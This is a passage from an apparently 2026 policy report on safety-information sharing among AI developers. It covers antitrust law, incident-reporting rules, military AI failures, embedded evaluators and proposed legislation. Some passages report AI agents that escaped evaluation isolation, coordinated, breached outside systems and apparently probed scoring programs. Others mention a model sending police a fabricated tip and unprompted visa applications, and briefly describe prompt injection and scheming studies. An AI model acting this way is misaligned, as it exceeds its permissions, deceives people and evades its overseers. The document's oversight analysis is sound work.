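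These companies had their own reasons to help. Microsoft is a large defence contractor and would have had to keep Claude out of its military work. OpenAI, whose models also refuse some requests, could one day be excluded on the same grounds. Their support therefore shows that the companies could defend a common interest while competing for the same contracts, but it is weaker evidence that their engineers still exchanged test results.

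Better evidence of working relations comes from the summer of 2026. In July, senior employees of several leading developers signed a joint statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They asked the government to support a worldwide effort to slow the automation of AI research. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging developers to slow down together while safety work caught up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him that day.

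Emil Michael has described the companies of Altman, Musk and Hassabis as willing to work on the Pentagon's standard terms. The three risk little by agreeing publicly, and none of them promised to share test results, but the dispute had clearly not made Anthropic an outcast among developers.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its member companies had signed a standing agreement to share safety information. Felstead lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, is not on the list, so at least one developer on the Pentagon's classified systems was outside the agreement.

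The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to the most advanced models. If Google's staff found a jailbreak that also worked on Claude, for example, they could warn Anthropic before criminals discovered it. Sharing is voluntary, so a member that disliked another's military work could share less without breaking the agreement.

The public knows very little about how the Forum's members exchange information. Without even a monthly count of warnings, nobody outside the Forum can tell whether they became more guarded after the Pentagon designated Anthropic.

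### What competition law forbids

In a 2024 submission to a US government agency, well before the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic said that regulators should explain which kinds of safety coordination competition law allows. Felstead argues that fear of an antitrust case can deter companies from working together even when it has little basis. That seems right, though a company that doesn't want to share its results could also use the law as an excuse.

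Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, and they use two methods to decide which restraints are unreasonable. They treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the companies' reasons. They assess most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks the legality of an agreement to slow AI development would depend on which method a court chose.

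The 2025 exercise seems legally safe by either method, because each company tested products that were already on sale and published the results. Sharing private results from an unreleased model is riskier, because a rival could learn how capable the next product is and roughly when to expect it, and might then feel free to delay its own. Testers learn most by examining a model before release, so the legal risk rises with the exchange's value for safety.

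The risk is greatest when developers agree on what to do about a bad result. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would stop work on it and notify the others. The others would also pause work on similar models until someone had investigated the problem and safeguards were in place. Felstead assesses four versions of the scheme:

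- If each developer decides independently whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If the developers sign a contract to pause together, a court may treat it as a restriction of output and condemn it without weighing the safety benefits.
- If each developer signs separately with the same auditor, and one model's failure obliges all of them to pause, the effect may be much the same. The auditor's independence would give them a better argument for the rule of reason.
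- If a law requires the pause, obeying it does not violate competition law.

A promise in OpenAI's charter could run into the same problem. OpenAI says it will stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead thinks OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing, but that working out the details with the rival might create an illegal agreement.

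Companies cannot count on safety as a defence to antitrust claims. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable. A developer that defends a joint slowdown by saying that racing is dangerous would be making a very similar argument. It would do better to show that the cooperation produces something customers want, such as a more reliable test.

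The same law also makes it risky for developers to take a common position on military uses. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor clients in Washington jointly refused new cases until the city raised their pay, and the Supreme Court held that this was illegal *per se*. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed not to sell the Pentagon a model without limiting its use for surveillance, the government could accuse them of a similar boycott. Courts might treat a refusal over uses more leniently than one over pay, but a company's lawyers would be reluctant to rely on that. Developers therefore have a strong legal reason to negotiate their military terms separately.

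### The lawsuit over slowing down

Six days after Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the essay and the three leaders' replies formed an illegal agreement to develop AI more slowly than competition would require, which would reduce the value of their subscriptions. They cite the July staff statement as a sign that the coordination had begun earlier.

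The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They say the law forbids competitors to "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", a phrase CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes from their case.

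Proving an agreement will be difficult. Executives can publicly share an opinion without promising one another to act on it, and courts have held that competitors who merely watch and follow each other do not violate section 1. Amodei's essay also weakens the claim that he had already made a deal, because he wrote that some forms of coordination would need the government's support and suggested "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". His first proposed step, placing outside evaluators inside each company, needs no agreement between competitors.

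The suit could discourage joint testing, although it does not challenge the practice. If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs' lawyers may demand messages that the companies exchanged about safety, and engineers who know this will be more careful about what they write to counterparts at other companies. The plaintiffs apparently do not care which of the four companies has limits on military use, so the case gives Anthropic and OpenAI the same reason to say less to each other.

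### Whether the White House Accord protects anyone

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The companies promised to meet regularly and establish safety standards, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Each company also promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, outside auditors, and an independent board committee to review the audits and see that the company fixes any problems.

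Anthropic signed the accord four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld its exclusion from Pentagon systems. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's controls as covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems without permission. The controls don't cover surveillance or autonomous weapons, which probably made it easier for Anthropic and its competitors to sign. Each company's audit reports go to its own board, so the regular meetings are the only part of the accord that might lead developers to share findings with each other.

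The accord probably does not protect these meetings, because it is voluntary and Felstead considers coordination safe only when a law requires it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement. Still, the president invited the companies to hold the meetings, so his own Justice Department would find it awkward to prosecute them for accepting. A judge applying the rule of reason might also take the invitation as evidence of a legitimate purpose.

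The accord also can't stop customers, competitors or state attorneys general from bringing antitrust cases, since they don't need the president's permission to sue. The companies' promise to meet and set standards might even help plaintiffs, who would otherwise have to prove that the competitors had agreed on anything. Discussing how to run a test would be legally safer for the companies than discussing when to release a model.

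The administration has shown little interest in giving AI developers more antitrust protection. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that in September Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions. AI companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, whose headline reflects the administration's view that the companies want to keep smaller competitors out. That suspicion is reasonable for an exemption that would let today's leading companies agree on how fast everyone develops AI, but it is less convincing for a waiver limited to warnings about jailbreaks or escaped agents.

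Ferguson is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, on which Michael sits. If officials ever offer a waiver, they could make it depend on a company's terms for military use. No public evidence suggests they have considered this, but it would let them also use permission to share safety information to pressure a company in a dispute over uses.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption. One pointed to industries' long history of using safety as cover for standards that harmed competition. But several wanted government guidance, and some suggested existing tools such as a business review letter from the Justice Department or an advisory opinion from the FTC, in which officials say how they would regard a specific plan. The Chamber had asked about slowing or coordinating the release of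 new capabilities, which is much harder to defend than sharing test results.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also offers some help. It directs courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research, and it limits the damages that plaintiffs can win if the partners have notified the government. Holland & Knight warns that the act only partly protects companies that want to slow development together. A plan by two developers to test each other's unreleased models, with rules to keep the results away from their product teams, would fit the act much better. They could take that plan to the Justice Department now, without first settling what either will sell to the Pentagon.

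## Incident reports and the gap around military use

Incident reports are harder to share than test results, especially when an army or intelligence agency was using the model. Developers can choose when to test a model and what to ask it, but they have little control over when or how it fails in real use.

### What incident data gives away

An incident report records what a model did, to whom and under whose supervision, while a poor test result shows what it might do. An injured party can therefore cite an incident report in court, and a regulator can use it to open a case. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop in May, distinguishes information sharing, a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated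 government body. An engineer who warns a counterpart at another company about a strange failure is sharing information. If the engineer's company puts the same facts in a formal notice, they become part of an official record, and its lawyers will want to review the notice first.

If a hospital's AI agent misreads a chart, the developer can usually describe the failure without naming the hospital. A useful report on a military targeting error would have to explain what the system was looking for, what data it had and what officers did with its answer. Removing those details would protect the operation, but other users would learn little from the report.

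Incident data also loses value quickly. A tester who loses a result can usually run the test again. Investigators, however, struggle to reproduce an incident later because AI systems may respond differently to similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They depend on logs from the time, which organisations typically keep for 90 days, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, a TechRadar opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga.

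### What developers have to report

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and evaluate AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), an analysis by a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, explains the central term, "control incident", as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. Unlike an ordinary cyber incident, which targets a computer system, a control incident originates in the AI system. The practices also cover near-misses, events that could foreseeably have become control incidents.

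Under the practices, a developer should notify anyone whose systems the agent compromised and meet its legal reporting duties. It should then voluntarily share details with CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. The last practice is to tell the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible, according to the news site The Vanguard USA.

Neither account mentions a military exemption in the practices, but their definition of a control incident leaves out much of what could go wrong in military use. If an attacker hides instructions in a document and the agent follows them, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it is not a control incident. If an enemy manipulated an army's model in this way, it would count only as a cyber incident. The definition also leaves out cases where a model stays within its task but gives a wrong answer. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations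 that train and evaluate agents, and say only that the practices "may also apply" to those that deploy agents.

NIST is considering a new part of its main incident-response guide that would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that cause harm, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. That part may address wrong answers from AI systems.

A week before the practices came out, the president's Super Intelligence Force had told developers that reporting security incidents was not voluntary, and that reporting and fixing them was a national security duty, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an Axios story. The story mentioned no way to check compliance and no penalty for ignoring the duty. On 17 October the force's head, Jay Clayton, who is also director of national intelligence, cited a recent incident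 as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). If the force was still considering a requirement, its earlier statement was probably a demand rather than a new legal rule. The force must send its recommendations to the president by about the beginning of February 2027.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. But the act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Because of the word "exclusively", a developer that sells one model to both hospitals and armies still has to report incidents at the hospitals. If the same fault appears first in an army's system,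 the act doesn't require anyone to report it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Some of these incidents are defined in terms of catastrophic risk, which under the law excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". The exclusion does not cover a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone, because that is a separate kind of incident. But it resembles the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause, since a use the government can defend as lawful is exempt from both the developer's policy and part of the state's reporting law.

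New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, so it is unlikely to cover much more federal military work than California's does. Neither state could make a developer hand over information the federal government had classified.

### Failures in military use

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot to assess information about the ship's cargo, and the chatbot misidentified the material, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly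 led US to seize Chinese ship*. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials checked the report and found the mistake.

CNN relied on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. The basic account is fairly credible because four people described the operation, but CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. A former senior official said the government's internal tools were "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff", according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. If so, the fault might also affect the developer's other customers, including allied militaries.

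None of the rules above would clearly have required a report to the developer or the public. The chatbot did what the analyst asked and got the answer wrong, so there was no control incident. Nobody died, and the user was a federal agency working outside Europe. The developer may not have known about the error. Anthropic, for example, cannot see what users ask Claude on the Pentagon's classified systems, so it cannot report a failure there unless the Pentagon tells it about the failure.

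There is less evidence that AI contributed to a deadlier case, a US missile strike on a girls' school in southern Iran on 28 February, in the opening hours of the war. Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons later asked for an investigation, citing public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated map data in a strike at Minab. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, the material they released did not independently establish either this failure or the one involving the ship. Another senator said there was no reason to believe AI had been involved in targeting in the war, but that she needed to "know that for a fact", according to Mehr News Agency's *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*. Mehr is an Iranian outlet with an obvious interest in the strike, but the two accounts suggest that senators were relying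 on the press for basic facts about it.

No public incident report from military use of a frontier model appears to exist, either from a developer or from a defence ministry. By contrast, the Mitiga executive counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents in training or evaluation that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. Classified military reports may still exist. *Pentagon inspector general leading oversight of Iran war* (Brest, 2026) reports that the inspectors general of the Pentagon and two other agencies are reviewing the war. The three senators want inspectors general to have unrestricted access to the evidence on both suspected AI failures, and want more of the findings made public.

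The Pentagon has also had trouble sharing lessons internally. Its working-level council on responsible AI stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not resume until August 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026), which summarises a review by Congress's audit office. During that gap, four parts of the department ran into problems that joint discussion could have eased. In February 2026, the division that set up the council had filled only three of its ten posts.

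Reporting duties are therefore weakest, and secrecy strongest, in the institutions whose use of AI causes the most disputes between developers and governments. But the secrecy depends more on who the customer is than on how it uses AI. Checking a ship's cargo is ordinary intelligence work that Anthropic's exceptions for foreign intelligence analysis might well have allowed, yet the failure stayed hidden for months. The European and Californian exclusions both became law before the Pentagon's memorandum of January 2026, so Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon did not create the gap.

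Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act, a bill from June 2026, would close part of the gap inside government. According to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*, it would require the Pentagon to record how it selected targets so that reviewers could examine an attack, and would give staff confidential channels for reporting misuse of AI. Such records would help an inspector general establish whether AI played a part in a strike like the one at Minab, but they would help a developer fix its model only if the Pentagon shared the relevant parts with it.

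### How two civilian breaches became public

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for anyone to download, suffered a break-in between 11 and 13 July 2026 and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents, which it had been putting through a cyber evaluation, were probably responsible.

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports of their own. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked. These findings are more useful to other developers than a bare notice of a breach. They are also more credible from METR than from OpenAI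 alone, which had an interest in how the breach was described. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, which gives other companies a reason to hesitate before publishing as much.

OpenAI took longer to notify the Australian government. According to TechRadar, it did so 84 days after an agent got into the Medicare portal of Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance. If Services Australia kept its logs for 90 days, it had six days left to save the records from the day of the breach.

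An interval of 84 days could mean that OpenAI was slow to notice the breach or that it was slow to tell anyone. Better monitoring would fix only the first problem. In another case, Anthropic said that one of its models had sent Philadelphia police a fabricated tip on 18 July, which went undetected for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. The Mitiga executive who collected these figures sells security services to potential victims, so he has a reason to stress the delays, but all three developers were slow.

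Neither OpenAI case arose from a dispute over permitted uses. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and was free to announce it, while Australia seems to have depended on OpenAI for the explanation. A military failure is likely to stay secret longer than either case did, because the customer may be the only party with the logs, and it can classify them. People hit by a strike can see the damage but cannot tell whether a model helped choose the target.

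### Reporting to a government in a dispute

A developer in a dispute with a government has good reason to worry about how officials will use its reports. The D.C. Circuit counted Claude's refusals at the CDC against Anthropic, although the company had helped to fix the problem. A lawyer who knows this will hesitate to report the next failure voluntarily, particularly to the NSA's centre, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon.

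The October practices do little to calm that fear. They do not address legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court, and National Law Review advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. Involving a lawyer in this way is sensible for a company that expects to be sued, but it may slow the report and make it less frank. Clayton has said that he wants a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with developers, but he has also said that the public wants government to be "the cop on the beat", and companies tend to be less candid with law enforcement.

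There is little sign so far that Anthropic has held back information. In August, while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, one of its test models submitted 19 visa applications through the State Department's website, after submitting one in May. Anthropic informed the department, according to a State Department official cited by UA.News, and told the Super Intelligence Force that the activity had stopped. It also published a report on several incidents, without naming the systems involved. The department had not processed any of the applications, and its systems were not compromised.

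This incident was easy to admit, and Anthropic's contract dispute was not with the State Department. Whether Anthropic has sent any report to the NSA's centre is unknown. The delays at OpenAI and Google, which were both on good terms with the Pentagon, also suggest that late disclosure has more ordinary causes than a dispute with the government. If Anthropic began to hold back reports, outsiders would find it hard to tell this apart from the delays across the industry.

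A bill before the Senate would leave developers less choice. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 5601 on 29 September, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). It would cover companies that have Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million and either spend heavily on AI research or use a model from a company that does. They would have to report acute national security risks to the Pentagon within 72 hours, and the defence secretary would then have seven days to inform Congress's armed services committees. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, adds that companies would have to disclose past evasions of their safeguards and actions their models took unprompted, and certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate.

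Anthropic's July 2025 agreement was worth up to $200 million, so the bill might cover the company even though the Pentagon has excluded it. If so, Anthropic would have to report regularly to the Pentagon on how its models misbehave, and officials could cite those reports to justify excluding it again. The bill's reporting duties fall on contractors, so the Pentagon would not have to tell a developer when the developer's model had misidentified a ship's cargo.

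## Arrangements proposed to keep cooperation going

Some proposals would bar officials from using a developer's safety reports against it, as the Pentagon could under S. 5601, or assign the testing to a party with no stake in the contract. Others would make testing compulsory, or have Congress decide which uses are allowed in order to reduce disputes.

### Limits on what a tester may do

A purpose limitation in a testing agreement lists what the tester may do with a model and with anything learned from it, and forbids all other uses. The tester's government must also accept the list, because the developer is usually more worried about what another agency might do than about the testers. The developer can then give the testers a model that refuses very little without expecting it to be used in a military operation.

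The closest equivalent in current US legislation is a confidentiality clause in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). The 16 June draft would exempt anything developers give the government's testing centre from public-records requests and bar officials from publishing it without the developer's consent. Federal, state, local and tribal governments could not use that material to regulate the developer's related activities.

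The clause protects developers from regulators, but Anthropic's trouble came from a customer. It doesn't mention military operations or purchasing, and the Pentagon could argue that excluding a supplier is a purchasing decision, not regulation. The bill also requires the centre's director to consult the defence secretary and the intelligence agencies. Adding a sentence that bars the use of test information in military operations or to exclude suppliers would close most of the gap.

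Private testers already have rules for compartmentalizing sensitive information. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates models for several developers, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", and applies them to nonpublic model access. Its team inside Anthropic doesn't share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. These rules cover only who has access, but they also limit use, because an officer planning a cyber operation can't use a model he has no account on.

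The main objection is that a government can break its promise in secret. A developer would struggle to prove that an intelligence agency had used a test copy in an operation, and the government could try to keep the evidence out of court as a state secret. The developer's best protection is to keep the model on its own servers, where misuse would at least leave a trace in the logs. But classified tests are run on government machines, so the developer has to trust the tester, and it can more easily trust a civilian institute than an agency that conducts operations.

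### A civilian testing body with its own legal basis

CAISI is a civilian body, but it exists by executive decision, so a commerce secretary can rename, redirect or close it without asking Congress. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told a hearing in January that it was "unhealthy" for every administration to set up a new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. He wants to establish the centre in law. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed at the same hearing but wanted it to concentrate on technical standards. If the centre worked only on standards, a law making it permanent would not protect any government testing.

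Members of Congress put forward at least four measures in 2026 that would establish the centre by statute:

- Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on 26 February. A Senate committee had approved an earlier version in 2024, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.
- Representative Ted Lieu included the centre in a broader bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), drafted in April.
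- Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft Great American AI Act on 4 June. It would authorise $100 million a year for three years, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported.
- The AI Security and Innovation Act, with $20 million a year in its June draft, reached the House on 18 June. The House science committee approved it a week later, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), an entry in the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker.

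The last of these seems to have gone furthest, but AIP lists no action on it since the committee vote. Roll Call (2026) reported that Obernolte said at the time that nobody could yet know how much money the centre needed, and that he expected a better figure by the time the bill was ready for the full House. Any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass before its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

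A legal basis would make the centre more permanent but not necessarily more independent. Under the June draft of the AI Security and Innovation Act, the commerce secretary appoints the director, who has no fixed term or protection from dismissal. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes the same method of appointment in the Great American AI Act. An administration could therefore remove another director after four days, as happened to Collin Burns. The June draft also lets the director decide whether to publish an evaluation, so it would not require the centre to end its present silence.

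The June draft would add a duty by stating that the director "shall" evaluate frontier systems from American developers. That instruction from Congress would give the director much stronger grounds to continue evaluating a company's systems if the president told every agency to stop using its technology. The developer could still refuse to take part, because its agreement with the centre would remain voluntary.

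Some people doubt that civilians know enough to run the most important tests. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework on 7 October that gives testing to both the government and outside groups. A committee aide told Roll Call that tests for biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while outside testers might be better at checking whether agents deceive their operators or escape. That division seems sensible, but it would leave the most sensitive tests with people close to the military, so a developer would still want a purpose limitation for those tests.

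### Evaluators inside the companies

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees. According to Holland & Knight, he compared them to the federal supervisors who work inside large banks. The evaluators would check that a company follows its own safety procedures, report incidents as they happen and assess its models. Because they would not be buying AI for military use, a dispute between a developer and the Pentagon would give neither side a reason to remove them.

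Anthropic announced its first full arrangement of this kind on 15 October, while it was still fighting its exclusion from Pentagon systems. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic reports that Anthropic fears leaks about the architecture because the evaluators may also work for its competitors.

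Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. METR published reviews of two other parts of that report on 20 October and 5 November, though it is unclear how much those reviews relied on the new access.

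Altman had promised to match Amodei's commitment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November and presented them as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good attempts. Apollo will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

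These terms fall short of employee access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the teams' members and chooses which staff they may interview. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but still welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to let these groups in. He also reports that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo does have a useful protection, since it can disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something and explain how that limits the conclusions.

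Companies still choose their evaluators. Anthropic pays for an embedded team from Accenture, a consultancy with which it already runs a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own requirements include financial independence, which Accenture doesn't seem to have. METR's right to publish and to criticise redactions addresses the objection better, since readers can at least see where the company intervened.

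Embedded evaluators would learn little about military use, because even Anthropic cannot see how its models are used on classified systems. They might still help with the question that decided the D.C. Circuit case, because evaluators who can inspect training could report whether Anthropic was teaching a government model to refuse military tasks. The Pentagon would then not have to rely only on the company's word. However, neither company has announced such a role for METR, and the Pentagon would have to trust a nonprofit that its opponent in court had chosen.

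### Testing that the law requires

A developer can leave any of these arrangements unless a contract binds it for a time. Mandatory testing removes that choice. The law specifies which models must be tested, who tests them and what happens after a bad result, so a company can't offer or withhold testing to get better contract terms.

Anthropic favours a law of this kind despite its quarrel with the government. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei described political institutions as very slow. Anthropic's proposal would require developers of the most capable models to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing a lenient one and would also address the main weakness of the embedded programmes.

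The Great American AI Act takes a milder approach. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization" to audit whether they follow the act's transparency rules, Cybersecurity Dive reported. A company could pass such an audit without having its model tested. Cantwell's framework would go further, with continuous testing against NIST standards and perhaps civil or criminal penalties, but it has no legislative text yet. Neither proposal is law, and President Trump's June order rules out compulsory approval before release.

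Compulsory testing gives a hostile government more leverage over AI developers. Officials could, for example, delay approval of Anthropic's next model until the company accepted an any-lawful-use clause. Under the voluntary system, Anthropic can stop working with the tester and release the model anyway, but under a licensing law it couldn't. The AI Security and Innovation Act avoids this danger by denying the centre any regulatory or enforcement power. The drawback is that everything remains voluntary.

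A better answer is to limit the officials' discretion. A statute could set a deadline for each test, require written reasons for a delay, let the developer appeal to a court, and leave the choice of evaluator to an assignment system. The statute should also bind the government, because if only the developer has duties, an agency in a dispute could take the model, run its tests and withhold the results.

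### Originator control and caveats

Intelligence services often share secrets with partners whose policies they dislike, and they have developed rules for doing so. Under *originator control*, a recipient needs permission from the service that produced a piece of information before passing it to another agency or country. American agencies mark documents covered by this rule "ORCON". A *caveat* adds a condition on use, such as the one Canada reportedly attached to its intelligence on drug boats.

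In AI testing, the developer would be the originator of the test model, and the institute would be the originator of its own questions. CAISSI's staff would need Anthropic's permission to show the NSA a working attack on Claude's safeguards, and Anthropic would need CAISSI's permission to show the institute's biology questions to OpenAI. The two sides would decide on each transfer separately, so they wouldn't have to agree about military AI in general.

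No public AI testing agreement appears to contain the full rule, but intelligence services have used it for decades. The case of Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer, shows why caveats matter. In 2002 the United States sent him to Syria, where his jailers tortured him. A Canadian commission of inquiry found in 2006 that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had given American agencies inaccurate information about him without attaching caveats, and that the Americans had very likely relied on that information when they decided to send him to Syria.

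Nobody can know whether a caveat would have protected Arar. The recipient can ignore a caveat, and the originator may find out late or never. Intelligence services still tend to respect caveats because a service that ignores them may receive less intelligence in future. This incentive is strongest between partners who expect to exchange intelligence for years. A developer that the Pentagon has already excluded has less to withhold, though its next model may be valuable, as the NSA's interest in Mythos suggests.

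### Statutes on the uses themselves

Congress could remove much of the dispute by deciding which uses are lawful. An any-lawful-use clause permits only what the law permits, so a statute against fully autonomous weapons or the mass profiling of Americans would add those limits to every contract with the clause. Anthropic could then accept the clause without giving up its two restrictions, and the Pentagon would keep its principle that elected officials, not suppliers, set the limits.

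Congress has considered several limits on the government's use of AI and personal data. In June 2026 Democratic lawmakers introduced bills to curb the Pentagon's use of AI, including Adam Schiff's HALO Act on targeting records. In 2023 members of both parties proposed to forbid AI systems from launching nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying data about Americans that they would otherwise need a court order to get. The House passed it in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. None of these measures appears to have become law.

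The data bill would have addressed only part of Anthropic's worry, because it would have reduced the records available to a model but left agencies free to profile people from records they already held lawfully. A law aimed at AI would have to limit the profiling as well, for example by requiring a warrant before an agency uses a model to combine a person's location, purchases and contacts.

Autonomous weapons are harder to legislate for because a ban without exceptions might leave soldiers undefended against threats like the hypersonic missile in Emil Michael's example. But the Pentagon's directive already exempts from senior review certain supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. Congress could write a similar exception. It would also have to specify more exactly than the directive does whether a person must approve each attack or only the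 operation.

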